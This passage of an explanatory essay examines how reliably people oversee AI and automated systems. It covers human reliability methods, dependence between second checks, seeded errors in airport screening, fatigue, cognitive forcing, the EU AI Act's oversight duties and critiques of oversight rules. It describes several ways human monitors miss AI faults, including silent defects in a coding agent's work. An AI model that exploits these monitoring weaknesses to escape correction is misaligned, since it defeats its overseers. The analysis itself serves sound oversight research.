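The largest test of these methods took place at a nuclear control room simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compares the performance of 14 licensed crews with predictions by 13 teams of analysts. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

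Each crew faced two kinds of emergency, each in a simple and a complex version. In the first kind, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded in the simple version. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally help locate the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

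In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start another form of cooling before the generators ran dry. Because of technical problems, only ten crews could be analysed. In the complex version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and seven of the ten crews failed. Many were so absorbed in the written procedure that they did not notice the abnormal levels on their displays. In one successful crew, an operator kept watching the levels and realised that the instruments were faulty. Overseers of AI face a similar problem when a system gives them wrong information with no warning.

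For a typical task in the burst-tube emergency, the analysts' highest estimate of the risk of failure was about 100 times the lowest, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme value at each end. In the other emergency, the difference was about tenfold. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic. Many underestimated the risk of failure on the hardest task in the other emergency, although most put it above 10%.

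Two teams disagreed even though both used SPAR-H. One treated most tasks as pure action because the crews were following procedures, which lowered the base probability from 0.01 to 0.001. One team counted the misleading instruments as complexity, which can multiply the probability by at most 5, and the other counted them as a fault in equipment design, which can multiply it by up to 50. Together, these two choices could change an estimate from 0.5% to 50%. HEART ranked the tasks in the first emergency well but did worse in the second.

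The benchmark could not check predictions of very low risk, because when none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%. It also was not designed to test whether different analysts get the same result from one method. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers a second benchmark, in the United States, and includes comparisons between analysts who used the same method.

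The NRC still found the methods useful. Taken together, the predictions correctly ranked the four hardest tasks in the burst-tube emergency, though individual methods often ranked tasks wrongly. Some analysts correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise their estimate of the error probability to match. Their descriptions could have helped a plant improve its training or displays even though their estimates were wrong.

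### What a second check adds

An organisation that cannot make one overseer reliable may add a second. If each overseer misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same faults, 20% still get through.

Most pairs of checks fall in between. THERP has formulas for these cases, and SPAR-H uses them too. The analyst judges how much a failure of the first check raises the chance that the second also fails. If the second check normally misses a share P of faults, the formulas raise that share to (1 + 19P)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 for high dependence. The table applies them to two checks that each normally miss 20% of faults.

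| Dependence | Second check misses, if the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

In SPAR-H, dependence is higher when the same people do both tasks, close together in time, in the same place and without new information. Two developers' errors would be more dependent if both approved an agent's work after reading the same summary than if each ran the code separately. The experiments with image labellers showed that reviewers also tend to miss the same items when faults are rare.

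All these figures assume that each person still misses only 20% of faults when someone else is also checking. If both relax because they count on each other, more than 20% could get through. HEART includes a small penalty of this kind, a factor of 1.2 for each unnecessary team member. The evidence for it is thin. The only relevant study Bell and Williams found from the previous 30 years reported that people failed a driving test more often when another learner was in the car.

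Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the arithmetic of independent checks to a researcher and an AI assistant that both look for laboratory hazards. The paper does not use SPAR-H or HEART. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, both miss the same 6%. If the researcher is tired and misses 50%, this rises to 15%. Radpour argues that an AI with many flaws can still make a laboratory safer, because it does not get tired and tends to miss different hazards than the researcher does.

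The 6% figure assumes that the AI and the researcher miss hazards independently. If the AI missed every hazard that the researcher missed, 20% would get through. Radpour recognises this and describes errors shared by people and AI as the most dangerous, for example when people defer to a wrong answer from the AI.

The researcher may also check less carefully because the AI is there. If the researcher misses 67% of the hazards that the AI misses, together they miss 20% of all hazards (0.3 × 0.67), and the laboratory is no safer than it was without the AI. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants with constantly reliable automation missed 67% of its failures. The tasks are too different for this to be a prediction about laboratories, but it shows that complacency can be strong enough to cancel the benefit of a second check.

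### Can the numbers be used for AI oversight?

SPAR-H's base probability of 1% probably does not transfer to most AI oversight. It describes trained control room staff responding to alarms, while an AI system's faults often come with no alarm. The programmers who supervised a coding agent missed 61% of its silent defects, although nobody had deprived them of sleep or put them in danger. To get from 1% to 61% with the corrected formula, an analyst would need a combined factor of about 150. For the testers who approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, the factor would be about 630.

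None of SPAR-H's eight conditions directly covers how often the machine is right or how rarely faults occur, though both strongly affect what overseers miss. An analyst could add factors for them, but would first need experiments to determine their size. The method also gives no false-alarm rate, so an analyst cannot use it to tell a skilled overseer from one who rejects everything.

The methods are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how often an overseer will fail. In the example, the probability of a diagnosis error under SPAR-H is 67%. Bringing training up to normal would cut it to 17%, restoring fitness would cut it to 29%, and reducing stress would cut it to 50%. Training also ranks first by HEART's factors, but stress ranks above fatigue. An employer could be fairly confident about starting with training for this overseer, but would need evidence from the job itself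 to choose the next remedy.

An overseer's miss rate can be estimated with seeded errors, which are planted in the work to test whether the overseer catches them. If an overseer misses 20 of 100 seeded errors, the true miss rate for errors like those is probably between about 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. Showing that an overseer is very reliable requires many more seeded errors. An employer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% would need about 300 without a single miss, all as hard to spot as real errors.

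## Which changes to the work help, and does the law require them?

Airports planted errors in their workers' tasks long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Security screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags and almost never see a real weapon or bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts fake threats into images of ordinary bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent described a similar idea in 1964 as a common suggestion for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

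Screeners traditionally search the image themselves instead of checking an AI system's conclusion. But screening is one of the few jobs in which employers have used seeded errors on a large scale.

### False threats in airport scans

TIP might improve detection by making threats less rare and by giving screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also measures each screener's hit rate, which an employer would need in order to pay bonuses for catching seeded errors.

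Hit rates on false threats separate better screeners from worse ones fairly consistently. Researchers at CASRA, a Swiss centre that studies airport security, measured this consistency, which psychologists call reliability, using four years of data from a European airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million false threats. A reliability of 1 would mean that two sets of false threats showed the same differences between screeners, and 0 would mean that the two results were unrelated. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of at least 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%.

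Reliability rose with the number of false threats, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the original reliability, and k is the new number of false threats each screener sees divided by the original number. If 100 false threats give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82 and 25 give only 0.37. An employer who plants 25 errors in each overseer's work therefore learns little about which overseers are better, though the pooled results can still show how well the group does.

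The screeners' hit rates on test images also predicted their results in covert tests with real prohibited items. People tried to smuggle these items past 474 of the screeners in 1,184 tests.

These data do not show that TIP improves detection, because they include no comparison group without it. The prevalence effect is a good reason to expect some improvement, since Epping and colleagues' image labellers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their feedback images showed such cells. But an airport can't put false threats in half of all bags without holding up the queue, so TIP's effect would probably be smaller. Screeners might also raise more false alarms, as the labellers did.

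Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images. Screeners who rated a representative sample of them saw visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Suppose a screener always spots the 24% with flaws and finds 70% of the rest. The measured hit rate is then 77%, seven percentage points higher than the screener would achieve on real threats as difficult as the unflawed images.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find. It also advises airports to allow for differences in difficulty, since a knife is harder to see from an unusual angle or in a cluttered bag. A software company that plants dangerous commands in a coding agent's requests would need similar variety. If every planted command deletes files, developers may learn to refuse deletions but still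 approve a command that leaks a password.

### Breaks, rotation and caseloads

EU aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. The rule fits Mackworth's finding that people recovered fully after a break, but the right interval depends on how busy the screeners are.

CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of working screeners. When their workload was high, their hit rate on false threats began to fall after ten minutes, by only 2% at first and then more steeply. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes a four-month field study in which 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20. In the longer sessions, hit rates held steady at low and average workloads but fell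 at high workloads because screeners sped up. An employer might therefore do better to shorten sessions during busy periods than to set one limit for all hours.

Medicine has stronger experiments on working hours, though they did not involve automation. In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on a schedule with shorter shifts. But in a trial he led in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, doctors made more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts (97 per 1,000 patient-days) than on the one with longer shifts (79). Those on shorter shifts also had more patients each, and the difference in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. Limiting hours can therefore reduce fatigue but overload staff if no more people are hired.

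The same trade-off would affect developers who supervise several agents. In the earlier example, where each agent's work needs two minutes of review every eight minutes, one developer working without breaks can keep up with at most four agents. A developer who follows the airport rule and rests for ten minutes in every 30 can keep up with at most two. These are upper limits, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many errors the developer would miss with fewer agents. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends giving overseers enough time for review but cites no measured effect of any particular limit.

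### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting a system's answer. Most commonly, they have to record their own decision before seeing the system's answer. As described earlier, people under time pressure departed less from an AI's answer when they saw it before deciding.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people, who used AI advice to replace ingredients in meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing the advice with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so overseers may therefore resist such designs or look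 for ways around them.

People who decide before seeing the AI's advice can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In the art experiment that Liu reanalysed, participants answered first, but wrong advice made them much less accurate. Recording the first answer does let an employer count such changes. The EDPS also suggests this use for tasks where time is not critical.

The main drawback is that overseers have to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the reason for using AI. A radiologist can look at a scan first, but a developer can't write a whole program before reading the agent's version. The developer could instead write a test beforehand, such as a charge and an equal refund, which would have exposed the billing defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment did not examine whether people who write tests first catch more defects.

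### Second reviewers and alerts

A second reviewer helps most when the two people's errors are independent. EDPS describes two arrangements. In sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, each decides without knowing what the other thinks, so neither decision influences the other.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. When hospital rules required a double check, the second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's result, and these checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The study was observational, so it can't rule out a benefit, but it shows how easily a rule requiring two checks can fail to produce two independent opinions.

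Breast cancer screening provides better evidence on where to use a second reviewer. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system scored one group's mammograms and marked suspicious areas. Only the mammograms with the highest scores went to two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 in the group with standard double reading. The AI group also required 44% fewer readings and had a similar rate of false positives.

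This is strong evidence that AI can direct human attention well. But the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show which change helped. A cancer that the AI scores as low-risk gets only one human reader, so the AI's blind spots matter more.

Older software had worse results. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that US radiologists had read with and without computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas. The radiologists found 85% of cancers with it and 87% without it, and those who worked both ways did worse when they used it. How much an alert helps therefore depends on its accuracy and on whether people still search the areas it leaves unmarked.

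Alerts can also respond to the overseer. After the Tempe crash, Uber used a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. Such an alert works even if the AI can't recognise its own errors. But it only makes people look at the screen or the road, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues found no overall benefit from chimes that reminded people to watch simulated drones.

### Making oversight bearable

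*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* examines what would make people want to oversee AI well. In four workshops, each with three participants, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every test and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they soon realised this was unworkable. They described feeling bored, tired or useless, and some felt guilty about taking marks away from students.

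The groups then designed paper versions of a better interface. The researchers compared these designs with SMART, a model in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The table shows some of the participants' ideas and a possible drawback of each.

| Aim | Participants' idea | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
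| Stimulating work | Sort out unusual or uncertain answers for review | Nobody checks the answers that look ordinary |
| Clear role | Remove the "accept" button for single tests | Harder to tell what the overseer has checked |
| Meaningful contribution | Focus on students who narrowly failed | Overseers pay less attention to marks that are too generous |
| Contact with others | Share odd answers with colleagues | Colleagues may influence one another's judgement |
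| Tolerable demands | Show progress and remind people to take breaks | Progress bars may encourage speed |

A meaningful goal can also change which errors people look for. One participant was happier when trying to save students from failing because of an AI error, and reasoned that extra points do no harm. This participant might catch more marks that were too harsh but miss more that were too generous.

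The workshops did not measure how many grading errors participants caught with either the original materials or the new designs. They also lasted only a few hours, so they can't show whether better work design keeps people attentive for months. The study helps explain why people dislike oversight and suggests what to test, but it is weak evidence that any of these features prevents missed errors.

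### Authority, overrides and reporting

An overseer who spots an error still needs to feel free to act. EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, each of which received different support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

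An employer could promise not to punish anyone who stops a system in good faith and for a reasonable cause, even if the system turns out to have been right. In the earlier example of an overseer who fears blame, removing that fear would let the overseer catch more faults but would also nearly triple the false alarms. Managers who make this promise have to accept the extra interruptions, or overseers will soon learn not to trust it.

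Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again, which is called a go-around, if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it approaches the runway. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for this. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots continued to land after about 97% of such unstable approaches. Most of these landings end safely, which may teach pilots that the rule is too strict. Formal authority and freedom from punishment are probably necessary, but they do not overcome long experience of breaking the rule and landing safely.

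Aviation also protects people who report mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Investigators can use the reports to find hazards before they cause a crash, but the number of reports does not show how safe flying is.

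In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their staff were probably more willing to talk about mistakes. An AI company that makes reporting safer should expect reports of missed errors to rise at first, and would need to seed errors into the work to find out whether overseers were actually missing more.

The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the whole system after a failure instead of blaming the overseer. If someone misses an alert, for example, investigators should ask why that person had so many alerts to manage. The advice is sensible, but neither the airline example nor the hospital study measures how much following it would improve AI oversight.

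### What EU law requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

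For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to assign competent and supported people is unchanged in the text as of July 2026, which Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

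None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed, so late standards will not automatically postpone them again. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

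The same regulation weakened a broader duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

Of the three overseers introduced at the start, only the clinician with the sepsis software is likely to benefit from Articles 14 and 26, because that software would probably count as a medical device. Software development is not one of the listed high-risk areas, and cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules.

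### Where the law stops short

EDPS lists 12 false assumptions about oversight. Comparing them with the two articles shows what the law leaves to employers, though EDPS itself does not offer a legal interpretation.

| False assumption | Closest duty in the AI Act | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automation does not affect people's judgement | Help overseers stay aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes their decisions |
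| Overseers have authority to decide | Give them authority | Whether managers discourage them from using it |
| Overseers can override the system | Provide a stop button or similar procedure | Whether they have time to use it |
| Overseers know what to do | Assign people with competence and training | Which failures the training covers |
| Overseers are able to do the task | Give them the necessary support | Breaks, hours and caseloads |
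| Overseers want to reduce the risk | No direct duty | Targets that reward speed or agreement |

The last gap matters because a deployer could meet the other duties and still undermine them by setting a target. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials were supposed to review the notices, but targets rewarded the number they issued, and many approved notices without a proper check.

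Another assumption on the list is that explanations improve oversight. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong AI recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. So an interface that explains its recommendations could help a provider meet the duty on interpreting output and still make errors more persuasive.

The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common each failure is. Some of the assumptions are true in particular cases. One is that people and machines work better together, and in the Swedish screening trial they did. So an employer has to test the combination it plans to use.

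The articles do not explicitly require rest breaks, caps on cases, seeded errors or an independent first decision, nor do they explicitly protect good-faith overrides. A regulator could treat some of these measures as part of the "necessary support", and technical standards could make them more specific.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that vague oversight rules can do more harm than good. It examines 41 policy documents that assume people can correct algorithms reliably, and concludes that most research contradicts this assumption. The rules may therefore make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who chose it to the employees who use it.

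Green cites the case of a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, which the police chief later called "sloppy". Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, requiring a human check let the department defend a technology it should not have used.

Green finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and telling judges to use discretion does not settle how much the score should count.

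The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence comes from risk scores and simpler prediction tools, so it can't show that people would fail to oversee every AI system.

One reply is to make the duty depend on how overseers perform in tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that overseers have been trained and have a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether overseers detect the system's errors and intervene correctly while monitoring it for a set time.

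Green's proposal includes such tests. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. It would test the oversight first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would review the evidence, and the agency would monitor the results after adoption.

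This would answer much of Green's objection. If a test showed that overseers missed 40% of serious errors, an agency could no longer present their approval as a reliable safeguard. Its leaders would also find it harder to blame an employee for missing a serious error, since they would have known the miss rate when they adopted the system.

However, Langer and colleagues point out that testing is expensive, needs experts in human behaviour and may have to be repeated when the system or its overseers change. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and small companies may struggle to pay for testing. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing only if the result is unclear. That would save money, but checklists are worst at detecting formal compliance, where every answer is clear but nobody is really checking, so this approach could miss it.

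A good test result also can't show that an organisation should use the system at all. Green argues that more accurate facial recognition could make police surveillance more harmful, and that effective oversight would make it harder to oppose. Green therefore wants lawmakers to ban some uses and to decide whether to allow the others before anyone tests the overseers.
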